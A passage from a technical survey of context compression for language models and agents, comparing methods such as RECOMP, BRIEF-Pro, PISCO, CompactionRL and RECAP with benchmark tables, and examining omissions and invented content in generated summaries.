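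| RECOMP, summary | 32–64 | 37.0 | 58.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-3.5 summary | 41–107 | 37.1 | 62.0 | 31.6 |
| Best sentences, chosen with the answer known | 32–70 | 60.2 | 79.3 | 41.8 |

The trained compressors cut the text to between 5% and 11% of its length and scored two to five points lower than the full passages. The selector in the last row beats the full passages by a wide margin, but it tries every sentence and keeps whichever one leads to the right answer, so some of its successes are luck. A more limited version, which also needs the answer, chooses only between GPT-3.5's summary and no text. It still reached 45.7 on Natural Questions, so knowing when to leave out a bad summary would add several points.

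### Questions that need several documents

Scoring sentences one at a time breaks down when an answer depends on two of them. Suppose someone asks which company makes the tablets that ran out at Mrs Okafor's clinic. The clinic note says that the 40 mg tablets ran out, and a supplier list says that Arden makes the 15 mg tablets and Belmore the 40 mg ones. With invented figures, the reader might give "Belmore" these probabilities:

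| Sentences given to the reader | Probability of "Belmore" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Tablets ran out | 0.01 |
| Belmore | 0.60 |
| Arden and Belmore | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.95 |
| Tablets ran out and Belmore | 0.97 |

The sentence from the note doesn't raise the probability of the right answer on its own, so a selector trained on separate scores for each sentence would learn to drop it. But removing it from the full set lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.50.

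*BRIEF-PRO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this second kind of test. The method starts from datasets that mark which documents hold the evidence, and removes sentences from the beginning and end of each marked document for as long as each removal makes the correct answer more likely. The remaining text is the target summary. In the example, this test would cut Arden and keep the other two. The method doesn't test sentences in the middle of a document, because Gu and colleagues assume that the important material tends to be there.

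They then make the input harder by adding sentences to each document, relevant or not, from around its original place in Wikipedia. The average context grows to 6,000 words, while the average target has only 200. They train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 45,200 of these examples with ordinary next-token prediction. As with RECOMP's summarizer, they use answer likelihood only to choose the targets before training.

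They tested the compressor on four sets of questions with contexts of 4,900 to 14,800 words on average. The scores below average exact match and F1 over the four sets:

| Compressor | Ratio | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 32.1 | 45.0 | 33.5 |
| BRIEF-Pro | 32× | 38.8 | 45.6 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 110× | 36.9 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| LongLLMLingua | 9× | 32.0 | 40.9 | 33.0 |
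| RECOMP, sentences | 33× | 24.8 | 33.0 | 29.2 |
| RECOMP, summary | 10× | 21.8 | 30.1 | 20.7 |

Here a deployable compressor does beat the full context, by about seven points with the two weaker readers. With the 70-billion-parameter reader the gain is 0.6 points, which is too small to mean much on sets of 200 to 254 questions. That reader's exact match rose on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, whose training questions supplied some of the seed data, stayed level on another set, and fell from 15.4 to 13.0 on LongSeal, which has the longest contexts. Removing irrelevant text seems to help mainly readers that are easily distracted by it, and the readers tested date from 2024 and early 2025. RECOMP was built for inputs of about 500 words, so its scores are weak evidence about its design.

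A compressor can also gather evidence in steps. *CompAct* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compressor that combines its summary so far with the next segment of text to produce a new summary. If the clinic note comes first, the summary can record that the 40 mg tablets ran out, which makes the Belmore line relevant when it arrives. If the supplier list comes first, the compressor has to decide what to keep from it before it has read which tablets ran out.

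*IterCOMP* (Yun and Kim, 2026) avoids that dependence on order by searching the same documents again when needed. It requires no training. It ranks sentences by a mix of embedding similarity and shared words, then asks a language model whether the selected sentences are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the model writes a follow-up question, such as "Who makes the 40 mg tablets?", and IterCOMP ranks the sentences again using that question. A cap on the number of rounds limits how much irrelevant text enters the prompt. On MuSiQue, HotpotQA and a third multi-document set, IterCOMP beat existing compressors on exact match and F1 with fewer tokens.

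This loop can't use an answer loss because the answer isn't known yet. It relies instead on the model's own judgment of whether it has enough evidence, and Yun and Kim measured how accurate that judgment is. They gave models either all the intermediate answers a question needed or only some of them. GPT-4o recognized incomplete evidence 97.8% of the time but complete evidence only 74.0% of the time, so its usual mistake would be an unnecessary extra round. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was riskier because, on two-step questions, it accepted incomplete evidence as sufficient 28.7% of the time, which would end the search before the second fact was found.

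### Soft tokens trained on answers

The same kind of loss can train a compressor that produces vectors. *PISCO* (Louis, Dejean and Clinchant, 2025) compresses each 128-token passage into eight vectors without seeing the question. It trains adapters for both the compressor and the reader on 453,000 questions with five passages each, with no pretraining on reconstruction or continuation. The loss has the same form as answer loss, but the answer comes from a teacher model that read the full passages. PISCO is therefore a form of distillation that uses a single written answer in place of the teacher's full probabilities.

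Louis and colleagues also tried the datasets' own reference answers, and so tested the two targets against each other. The figures are average accuracy on five question sets at 16×:

| Source of the training answers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Solar 10.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Llama 70B as teacher | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B as teacher | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
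| Solar 10.7B as teacher | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Reader with the full passages, for comparison | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training on the reference answers gave the worst results, and training on answers from the largest teacher in the table gave the second worst. Louis and colleagues found that Mistral and Solar often justify their answers from the passages, which would explain much of the difference. A reference answer may be only one or two words long, so the loss rewards storing only what helps predict those words. When the target answer quotes its evidence, the loss also rewards storing that evidence. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, however, which counts an answer as right if it contains the reference anywhere, so a longer answer has more chances to be counted as right.

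In early experiments, training on reference answers also made compressors worse at finding a planted sentence in a long text than they were after pretraining alone, while training on a teacher's answers made them better.

CompLLM, by Berton and colleagues, moves further from answer loss. It compresses each segment of up to 20 tokens separately into half as many vectors, so a system can store the vectors and reuse them in other prompts. During training, the reader first answers from the full text, and nobody needs to check whether the answer is right. Training then minimizes the difference, at each layer, between the reader's internal activations at the answer tokens when it is given the full text and when it is given the vectors.

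Although the compressor was trained to imitate the model reading the full text, the model answered more questions correctly from compressed text on contexts of 128,000 tokens. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 2% with the full text to 38% with the compressed text, and Qwen3 4B's rose from 1% to 26%. The likely reason is that training used sequences of at most 2,000 tokens, which small models read well, so the compressor learned to imitate a competent reader, while at 128,000 tokens the same models could barely use the full text.

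### Unasked questions, guesses and known answers

Like distillation, answer loss does not reward a query-agnostic compressor for keeping details that no training question depends on. PISCO's mixed results outside its training domain are consistent with this. Its scores matched those of the full-text readers on several sets of questions about science, technology and leisure. But on ParaphraseRC, a comprehension test about film plots, accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.38 with Llama and from 0.49 to 0.38 with Mistral. Gu and colleagues warn that a compressor trained to pick out evidence in prose may fail on code, where a later step can need the exact text of any variable definition or function signature.

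A query-aware compressor carries a different risk because it can answer the question itself, as in the palindrome experiment, and may pass on a wrong guess. Xu and colleagues measured how often Flan-UL2 repeats such guesses on Natural Questions. When a GPT-3.5 summary lacked the right answer, Flan-UL2 still took its answer from the summary 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the five passages and 39% for RECOMP's summaries. Since 55% of GPT-3.5's summaries lacked the right answer, Flan-UL2 copied a wrong one on nearly half of all questions, compared with about a quarter for RECOMP's summaries. This probably explains why both kinds of summary led to the same final score, even though GPT-3.5's contained the right answer more often (45% against 34%).

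The usefulness filter checks whether a summary leads to the right answer, but not whether the documents support the summary. If GPT-3.5 adds a correct fact from memory, the summary still passes. Xu and colleagues did not train their compressor for faithfulness, and when they checked samples by hand, the documents fully supported its summaries less often than GPT-3.5's.

Gu and colleagues' table shows how much a reader model's score can depend on what the compressor keeps. GPT-4.1-nano scored 5.5 points higher when it read its own summary than when it read the full documents. Summarizing first may have helped it, as working in two steps often does. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 5.7 points lower with those same summaries than with the documents, because the weak compressor had discarded evidence that a better reader would have used.

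The third weakness is that the loss doesn't reward keeping evidence for questions the reader model can already answer. If $p(y \mid q)$ is near 1 without any text, no sentence can raise it much. Flan-UL2 answers almost half of TriviaQA without any text. RECOMP treats an empty summary as the right output when the text doesn't help, which saves tokens but leaves the user with no source to check. When BRIEF-Pro prunes text for a question the model can already answer, removing a sentence changes the probability only slightly, up or down, so chance may decide which sentences are removed.

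On Natural Questions, even the best sentences in hindsight contained the right answer only 34% of the time, yet they led the reader to it 60% of the time. So for at least 26% of the questions, the reader answered correctly from a sentence that didn't state the answer, presumably because it could already answer the question or needed only a hint. Another reader may need more than a hint. When Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B text chosen for Flan-UL2, the trained selector was sometimes no better than an ordinary search model.

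### Stored but not used

A model can answer wrongly even when the compressor has kept the necessary detail. Like reconstruction loss, answer loss combines the uncertainty an ideal reader would still have, which only a better compressor can lower, with the loss added when the actual reader fails to use information in the compressed context.

PISCO's early experiments suggest that the reader's failure can account for much of the loss. Some compressors learned in pretraining to reproduce text almost perfectly, with RougeL above 0.99, so they had not simply lost the facts at that stage. Yet they answered questions no better for it, and across many pretraining runs the correlation between copying and question answering was only 0.20.

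A reader might use such vectors better if it were trained to write out the relevant details before answering. With the clinic note, it could first write that the dose went from 40 mg to 15 mg and then answer from those words, which it can attend to like any other text. This can't restore anything the vectors have lost, and a training reward based only on the final answer would not measure whether the written details were right.

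*MEMENTO* (2026) describes a related problem in models that compress blocks of their own reasoning as they work. After ordinary fine-tuning, they solved nearly the same mathematics problems as the original models, but less reliably. A majority vote over two or three attempts matched a single attempt by the original. This shows that the ability survived, but not that compression did no harm, since the original would presumably gain from voting too. Reinforcement learning could then make successful attempts more common.

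When accuracy was the only reward, the models also learned to write fewer and longer blocks, which left more of their reasoning uncompressed at any one time. The researchers had to cap block length, but peak cache memory still rose from 1.08 to 1.48 GB, compared with 2.71 GB without compression.

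## Rewarding summaries for the success of an agent's task

An agent working through a long task builds up a history of actions and results. A coding agent might need a file path from that history ten steps later and an error message fifty steps later, and nobody can write down those needs in advance as questions with answers. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore score a summary by whether the agent using it completes its task.

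Let $R$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The value of adding a detail $d$ to a summary $z$ is then

$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, d] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z]$$

When a summary is rewarded for the agent's success, a detail that the agent can easily look up again adds little value, and a user's instruction adds none if the test of success doesn't check it. Suppose an agent succeeds if it orders the right tablets for Mrs Okafor. Its summary must include the new dose, but it must keep the "not" in the statement about side effects only if a later step depends on why the clinic cut the dose.

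### How agents compact their history

An agent alternates between actions, such as running a command, and observations, such as the command's output. In compaction, the software around the agent instructs a language model to summarize this history when it nears a set length. The agent then continues from a new context that contains the original task, the summary and usually the last few turns word for word. Each later summary covers the previous one and everything since, so a detail from the start of a long task stays in context only if every summary includes it.

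*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings. Its system compacts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in a window of 64,000 or 80,000, keeps the last two turns, and compacts at most three times per task. Other systems compact much earlier because models get less accurate as the context grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's advice to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

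Some agents decide when to compress their own context. In Context-Folding, a 2025 method, the agent opens a branch for a subtask and replaces the steps in that branch with a short report when it has finished.

### The instruction as the objective

If nobody trains the summarizer, the instruction, rather than a loss, specifies what to keep. The instruction in *CompactionRL* lists nine things to include, among them the user's requests, the files examined, the errors and the pending tasks. It also requires exact commands and error text "when those details matter for the work to continue". The model must judge which details matter, so in hard cases its choice depends on the preferences it learned in general training.

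The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, compared several instructions on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. They limited the context to 4,096 tokens and ran each of 168 tasks twice, using the same model as agent and summarizer. These are the percentages of successful runs:

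| What the agent keeps | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Recent turns only | 63.7 | 58.3 |
| Summary, OpenClaw's instruction | 71.4 | 46.1 |
| Summary, Hermes's instruction | 65.2 | 37.8 |
| Summary, ACON's instruction | 62.5 | 40.2 |
| Summary, TRACE's instruction | 77.1 | 84.5 |

OpenClaw and Hermes are agent frameworks with hand-written compression instructions. ACON, a 2025 method, improves its compression instruction automatically. It collects tasks that an agent completed with its full history but failed with a compressed one, and a language model revises the instruction to prevent such failures. The table shows the better of ACON's two versions with MiniMax-M3.

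Min and colleagues object that the outcome of a whole task is weak evidence of any one summary's quality, because an agent can recover from a bad summary or fail for another reason after a good one. Their method, TRACE, tests each summary at the point where it replaces the history. The agent continues for a few actions from the same saved state of the apps, once with the old context and once with the new summary. The score is the number of extra actions with the summary that the apps reject or that repeat earlier calls. A language model then reads the better and worse summaries from 12 such points and rewrites OpenClaw's instruction. The researchers chose among five rewrites by counting the development tasks that the agent completed in both of two runs.

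TRACE had another advantage because the model that rewrote its instruction also read the agent's system prompt, which includes AppWorld's rules, such as that variables from earlier code remain available. This information may account for part of TRACE's lead. With Kimi, TRACE's instruction beat OpenClaw's by 38 points and the full history by 1.8, although the researchers had developed it with MiniMax. The 38-point gap may mean that the other instructions led Kimi to repeat some specific mistake.

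### One reward for many summaries

Reinforcement learning can train the summarizer. The model attempts a task, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. How much each token's probability changes depends on its advantage, an estimate of how much better the attempt went after that token than expected.

MEM1 and MemAgent, both from 2025, use task rewards to train a memory that the model keeps rewriting. A MEM1 agent updates a short internal state at every turn and drops the older turns. MemAgent reads a long document in pieces and overwrites a fixed-length memory after each piece. The reward for its final answer trains all the earlier updates. According to Li and colleagues, ReSum trains an agent to continue from summaries but doesn't train the summarizer, while SUPO trains both the agent and the summarizer. SUPO attempts each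 task several times, compares each attempt's reward with the others', and gives every part of an attempt the same advantage.

A single reward at the end of a task is a poor measure of the quality of a summary written many steps earlier. Suppose a summary omits that the 40 mg tablets have run out. The agent tries to order them, gets an error, orders 15 mg tablets instead and succeeds, so the bad summary receives the full reward. In another attempt, the summary is perfect, but the agent later orders for the wrong patient, so the summary is penalized. These errors in the reward average out over enough attempts, but repeating long tasks takes a lot of computation.

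CompactionRL also relies on one reward, but it adds a critic, a second model that predicts the eventual reward from the current context. A token gets a high advantage if the critic's predictions, or the reward itself, turn out better after it than before. To train on each stretch between compactions separately, the method places the final reward at the end of every stretch. That would make an early summary seem much closer to the outcome than it was, so the method shrinks the advantage by the amount of work that came later:

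$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

Here $A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ computed within stretch $s$, $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens in later stretches, and $\gamma\lambda$ is a discount slightly below 1. With a discount of 0.9999, a summary followed by 20,000 such tokens keeps about 13.5% of its local advantage. Li and colleagues describe this scaling as an approximation. It discounts the final reward correctly, but it also shrinks the effect of any change in the critic's estimate immediately after the summary, even though that change is not distant.

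They trained two open models on programming tasks and tested them on 200 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. All the percentages below are with compaction switched on during the test:

| Training | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
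| Without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| With compaction, summaries untrained | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench came from practice at continuing from summaries, but on Terminal-Bench nearly all of it came from training the summaries. The standard deviations over three test runs were mostly 1 to 3 points, so the smaller differences on SWE-bench are uncertain.

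How the method assigns credit also affected the results. Without the discount for later work, GLM-4.5-Air scored 63.0 on SWE-bench. A version modelled on SUPO scored 61.8. Averaging the loss over stretches instead of tokens lowered the score to 60.0, about the same as without training, perhaps because this averaging gives more weight to attempts with more compactions.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent fixed 50.5% of the bugs with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B. The highest and lowest rates differ by 6.5 points, or 13 of the 200 tasks, and Li and colleagues give no error margins. The difference is still notable because the agent compacted its context only about once per task.

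Training with CompactionRL made summaries longer and more detailed, but they became shorter when the summary tokens were left out of the training. Claude Opus 5 rated the trained model's summaries 3.52 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 for those of a model trained without compaction. One of the weaker summaries reported an old database failure as the current test status, even though a later run had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

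### Comparing the agent's next actions

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a reward that arrives much sooner. After each compaction, they compare the agent's behaviour given the compacted context $\tilde{h}$ with its behaviour given the history $h$ that it had before:

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{j} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the agent's probabilities for its next token, and $s_j$ is everything that happened between the compaction and token $j$. The sum runs over the agent's tokens until the next compaction. This is a distillation loss with reverse KL divergence, using the agent's own later steps as the training prompts.

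Training to lower $D$ changes the model in two ways. Every token in the summary receives the same reward, $-D$. The agent also learns to choose the actions it would have chosen with the full history, using a separate training signal for each action token. The model still receives the ordinary reward for completing the task.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window and tested each part separately. BrowseComp-Plus consists of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents.

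| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Tokens per summary, BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 | 1,146 |
| With the summary reward | 56.7 | 47.9 | 1,788 |
| With distilled actions | 60.3 | 47.1 | 468 |
| With both (RECAP) | 62.8 | 51.1 | 709 |

A more direct reward for summaries did little by itself, and on the search questions accuracy fell while the summaries got longer. The reward clearly helped only when the agent was also learning to act on a summary. A model trained and tested with a 128,000-token window and no compaction scored 63.8% and 55.5%, which RECAP nearly matched in search but not in coding.

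These results come from one small model, and they depend on how much weight the new signals get. On SWE-bench, two of the four weights the researchers tried scored slightly below the task reward alone. The comparison also stops at the next compaction. If the first summary drops a detail the agent needs only after the second, $D$ doesn't measure the loss, and the task reward is again the only signal.

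Slipstream makes a similar comparison while an agent is working, without any training. The agent continues with its full history while another copy of the model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps on average, and a judge checks whether the summary contains the facts and the plan behind those steps. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

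Chen and colleagues give examples of what can go wrong. In one, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary described the task as removing the function everywhere, and the tests then failed. In another, the agent had three candidate answers to a search question, and the summary left out the correct one. Omissions caused about 90% of the failures they found.

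With two open models and compaction at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, Slipstream raised accuracy on SWE-bench by 2.6 to 8.8 points. On search questions, with compaction at higher token limits, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 4.6 points. Tasks also took 11% to 40% less time because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. In a test with one of the models, writing summaries in parallel without checking them produced most of the speedup but didn't improve accuracy.

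The check works because most errors show up quickly. Among the summary errors that visibly changed a coding agent's actions, 88% did so within three steps, and for search agents all did so within two. The judge misses errors that appear later. For example, a summary could omit a dose that the agent won't need for another fifty steps without affecting any step the judge sees.

### When two histories can share a memory

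*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* develops a theory of what an agent can safely forget. For a query $q$, let $\mu_q(h,a)$ be the expected reward, between 0 and 1, for taking action $a$ after history $h$. The cost of an action is how far it falls short of the best one:

$$\Delta_q(h,a) = \max_{a'} \mu_q(h,a') - \mu_q(h,a)$$

When the memory stores history $h$ as state $m$ and the agent takes action $\pi(m)$, the decision distortion $\Delta_q(h,\pi(m))$ is the loss from taking that action after $h$. An agent that sees only the memory must act the same way after every history stored as the same state. A group of histories can therefore share a state with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ if and only if some single action loses at most $\varepsilon$ after each of them.

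Take two versions of the clinic note. In one, the clinic cut Mrs Okafor's dose because the 40 mg tablets had run out, and in the other it did so because of side effects. The 40 mg tablets are now back in stock, and an agent has to decide what to order. With invented rewards:

| Action | Reward if tablets ran out | Reward if side effects | Larger of the two costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 40 mg | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
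| Order 15 mg | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Ask the doctor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two histories can share a state if a loss of 0.2 is acceptable, because asking the doctor is nearly the best action in both cases. If the agent couldn't ask, the smallest possible loss would be 0.6, and the memory would probably have to record the reason for the cut. While the 40 mg tablets are still out of stock, 15 mg is the right order in both cases, so the memory can drop the reason without any loss.

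Finding the best memory is hard in general. Checking pairs of histories is not enough, because each pair among three histories may share a good action even though no action is good for all three. The paper proves that deciding whether $K$ states can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete, even when every reward is known. The proof starts from the standard problem of covering a set of items with as few of the available subsets as possible, and turns it into a memory problem. Items become histories, subsets become actions, and an action is good for the histories in its subset.

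The paper's practical method, DeMem, puts two histories in separate states only when the data show that no single action suits both. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, it scored 0.911 with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and 0.920 with GPT-4.1-mini. The best competing memory system, Mnemis, scored 0.888 and 0.906, and the readers scored 0.681 and 0.763 when given the full conversation. DeMem's lead over Mnemis is smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.04. The results support using a good memory system with these older models, but they don't show that the gain comes from organizing the memory around decisions.

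The theory differs from compaction in two of its assumptions. DeMem chooses the memory state after seeing the query, which it can do because it limits what the agent reads, not what the system stores. Agents usually have to compact before they know what they will need, which takes far more memory, as in the INDEX problem. If a history contains 20 independent yes-or-no facts, two states are enough when the query about one of them is known in advance, but guaranteeing a correct answer when it isn't takes $2^{20}$ states, about a million.

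The theory also assumes a fixed, finite list of actions whose rewards can be learned by trying them, which an agent that writes code doesn't have. Even with such a list, the guarantee requires many trials. With 100 situations, 10 actions, 1,000 rounds, a 5% chance of error and a resolution of 0.1, the paper's formula requires about 20,000 trials of each action in each situation, far more than the 1,000 rounds provide. On the conversation benchmarks, DeMem uses a simpler test for conflicting answers. The theory also treats each decision as separate, but an agent's action changes the history it will have to compact next.

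### Tests of current models

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 recent models write summaries for agents. They took 200 tasks that a fixed agent had completed in all three attempts. They stopped one attempt at each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had each model summarize the history in 10% of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary and was allowed only as many actions as the original attempt had left.

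On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). With Claude's summaries, it completed 81.2% of the coding tasks, 62.0% of the search tasks and 40.0% of a small set of office tasks.

The summaries don't account for all of the missing 43%. An agent with its full history might also need more actions than the original attempt did, and the main results don't include a full-history control. The 10% limit is also severe for coding, where the histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, too short for most agents to compact.

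Search got harder as the history grew, while coding got easier:

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary (%) | Coding, with summary (%) | Coding, no summary or history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

A coding agent's edits stay in the files, so it can often continue without a record of how it made them. The average summary didn't help at the earliest point, but later it added about 14 points, presumably because it recorded decisions and failed attempts that the files don't show. A search agent's progress exists only in its history, so anything the summary omits is lost unless the agent finds it again.

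Failed attempts were 18 percentage points more likely to include repeated work when their summaries had left out something critical. An agent that repeats finished steps can run out of actions even if it makes no other mistake. Summaries presented a guess as settled in 56.7% of the attempts that ended early with a wrong result, compared with 46.0% of those that ran out of actions.

Min and colleagues found that agents repeat work even when they could look everything up again. In AppWorld, the apps keep their data, so an agent can recover most lost facts with another call. On the development tasks, dropping the oldest turns worked as well as writing summaries at limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest limit, where they scored 72.8% against 42.2%. On the separate test tasks, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, MiniMax-M3 did better with OpenClaw's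 summaries than with recent turns only, while Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse.

They attribute this to summaries weakening the effect of recent events on the agent's next action. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the agent's choice of action moved from the choice it would make with the full history. The distance was 0.149 when the latest turns were kept word for word, 0.233 when they were summarized, and 0.289 when they were left out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the effect of those turns.

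Agents working from summaries also had trouble recognizing that they had finished. With a 2,000-token limit, they stopped when the task was complete in 44.6% of samples, compared with 77.2% when the system had dropped old turns and 66.6% with the full history. Compaction also made success less consistent. MiniMax-M3 succeeded in both of two runs on 77.4% of the test tasks with its full history, but on only 59.5% with OpenClaw's summaries.

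Keeping recent turns word for word may matter less once a model has learned to write summaries for its own use. When Li and colleagues removed the last two turns from the context of their trained GLM-4.5-Air, its score on SWE-bench fell only from 66.4% to 66.0%. This result may not carry over to search, because coding agents can also check the files.

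## Invented and distorted content in written summaries

A compressor that writes new text can lose details, as any compressor can, but it can also state things that aren't in the source. The table shows seven kinds of error, each in a one-sentence summary of part of the clinic note.

| Error | Summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The clinic cut Mrs Okafor's dose on 3 May. | The new dose is missing |
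| Contradiction | The clinic cut Mrs Okafor's dose to 20 mg. | The note gives 15 mg |
| Unsupported addition | Mrs Okafor's doctor approved the cut. | The note mentions no doctor |
| Lost qualifier | Parking is free. | It is free only on Sundays |
| Reversed negation | The cut was due to side effects. | The note denies this |
| Changed scope | The clinic cut its patients' doses to 15 mg. | The note is about one patient |
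| Guess restated as fact | The lower dose is temporary. | The shortage makes this likely, but the note doesn't say it |

Some of these overlap. A reversed negation is one kind of contradiction, and a lost qualifier is an omission that changes the meaning of the remaining words. To find plain omissions, someone has to look for each detail of the source in the summary, because checking the summary's statements against the source can't reveal what is missing.

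Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, list similar errors and add two that matter in long conversations. A firm requirement can become vague, as when "Output only runnable HTML" turns into "provide code", and an option the user rejected can reappear as if it were still open.

### Faithful to the source or true

A summary is faithful if the source supports it and true if it matches the world. Suppose the clinic cut the dose on 4 May, but the note gives the date as 3 May. A summary that repeats the note's date is faithful but false, and correcting the date to 4 May would make it true but unfaithful. Knowledge overwriting in soft tokens raises the same problem, since a model's prior knowledge is sometimes more accurate than the text.

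In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) used language models to label 300 entries about decisions and remaining work in summaries that an agent worked from. An entry was labelled supported if the agent's apps or an earlier summary had established it, and correct if following it would not break any of the task's checks. Of the supported entries, 92.2% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the unsupported ones. Only 24 entries were incorrect, too few to detect a modest difference, but checking sources is clearly a poor way to find false statements in this setting. Checking sources would matter more for a patient's record, because an unsupported statement about a dose can be dangerous even if such statements are usually right.

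### Why training allows invention

Many summarizers learn by maximizing the likelihood of reference summaries. For a source $x$ and a reference summary $s$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

This loss rewards the model for writing whatever the reference summaries contain. If they often include facts that aren't in their sources, the model learns to add unsupported facts too. Like reconstruction loss, it weights every word equally, and invented words are usually a small part of a fluent text.

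In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small open models summarize news articles and dialogues, and GPT-4o marked every span inconsistent with the source. GPT-4o found such spans in 17% to 30% of the summaries by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, depending on the dataset, and in 64% to 83% of those by a 1-billion-parameter one. In the larger model's faulty summaries, the marked spans made up only 8% to 23% of the tokens. In one dialogue, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the store's address, but a fine-tuned model's summary has Robert providing the address.

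They then trained models to avoid the marked tokens. Their most effective loss, unlikelihood, adds $-\log(1-p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}))$ for each marked token $s_t$. A marked token adds 3.3 bits to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 0.15 bits if the probability is 0.1. This training improved faithfulness on automatic metrics, but one of those metrics used GPT-4o, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to avoid text that GPT-4o scores poorly.

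Answer loss has no term that penalizes invented details, so it lets them through, as RECOMP's usefulness filter does. The reader model can get Mrs Okafor's dose from "She takes 15 mg, on her doctor's advice" just as well as from "She takes 15 mg", although there is no advice in the note. An agent ordering her tablets will succeed with either sentence, so a task reward doesn't penalize the invented detail unless it makes a later step fail.

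### How often summaries go beyond their sources

Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EFFCOMP*, compared RECOMP's summarizer and CompAct, which both write new text, with their own compressor, EffComp, which only copies sentences. For 7,405 HotpotQA questions, they gave three language models the retrieved documents and the compressed text and asked whether the documents entailed the text, contradicted it or did neither. They counted "neither" as a hallucination along with contradiction. These are the percentages of compressed texts that the judges did not consider entailed:

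| Compressor | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude 3 Haiku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP, summary | 54.3 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 53 |
| CompAct | 18.8 | 49.4 | 33.3 | 34 |
| EffComp | 14.0 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 25 |

EffComp copies sentences from the documents, so nearly all of its output should pass. Much of its 25% failure rate must be judging error, especially as GPT-4.1 nano labeled 38.0% of the copied texts as contradictions, while the other two judges labeled 2.6% and 4.2% that way. A few failures may be real, since a sentence from one document can contradict another document. If EffComp's failure rate is roughly the rate of false alarms, the differences between methods are more informative than the totals. RECOMP's rate is 28 points higher than EffComp's, and CompAct's is 9 points higher, or only 5 with Gemini as the judge.

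RECOMP's summarizer was also at a disadvantage because it was built for much shorter inputs than the 30 retrieved documents used here. The "neither" category also includes reasonable inferences. A strict judge could reject "The clinic cut the dose because the 40 mg tablets had run out", since the clinic note never states the cause outright.

Some of the errors were serious, though. In one example, the retrieved documents listed Ben Stein in the cast of *The Mask*, which Charles Russell directed. RECOMP's summary put Stein in *The Shadow*, directed by Russell Mulcahy, and the reader model answered "Russell Mulcahy".

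### Summaries that change a decision

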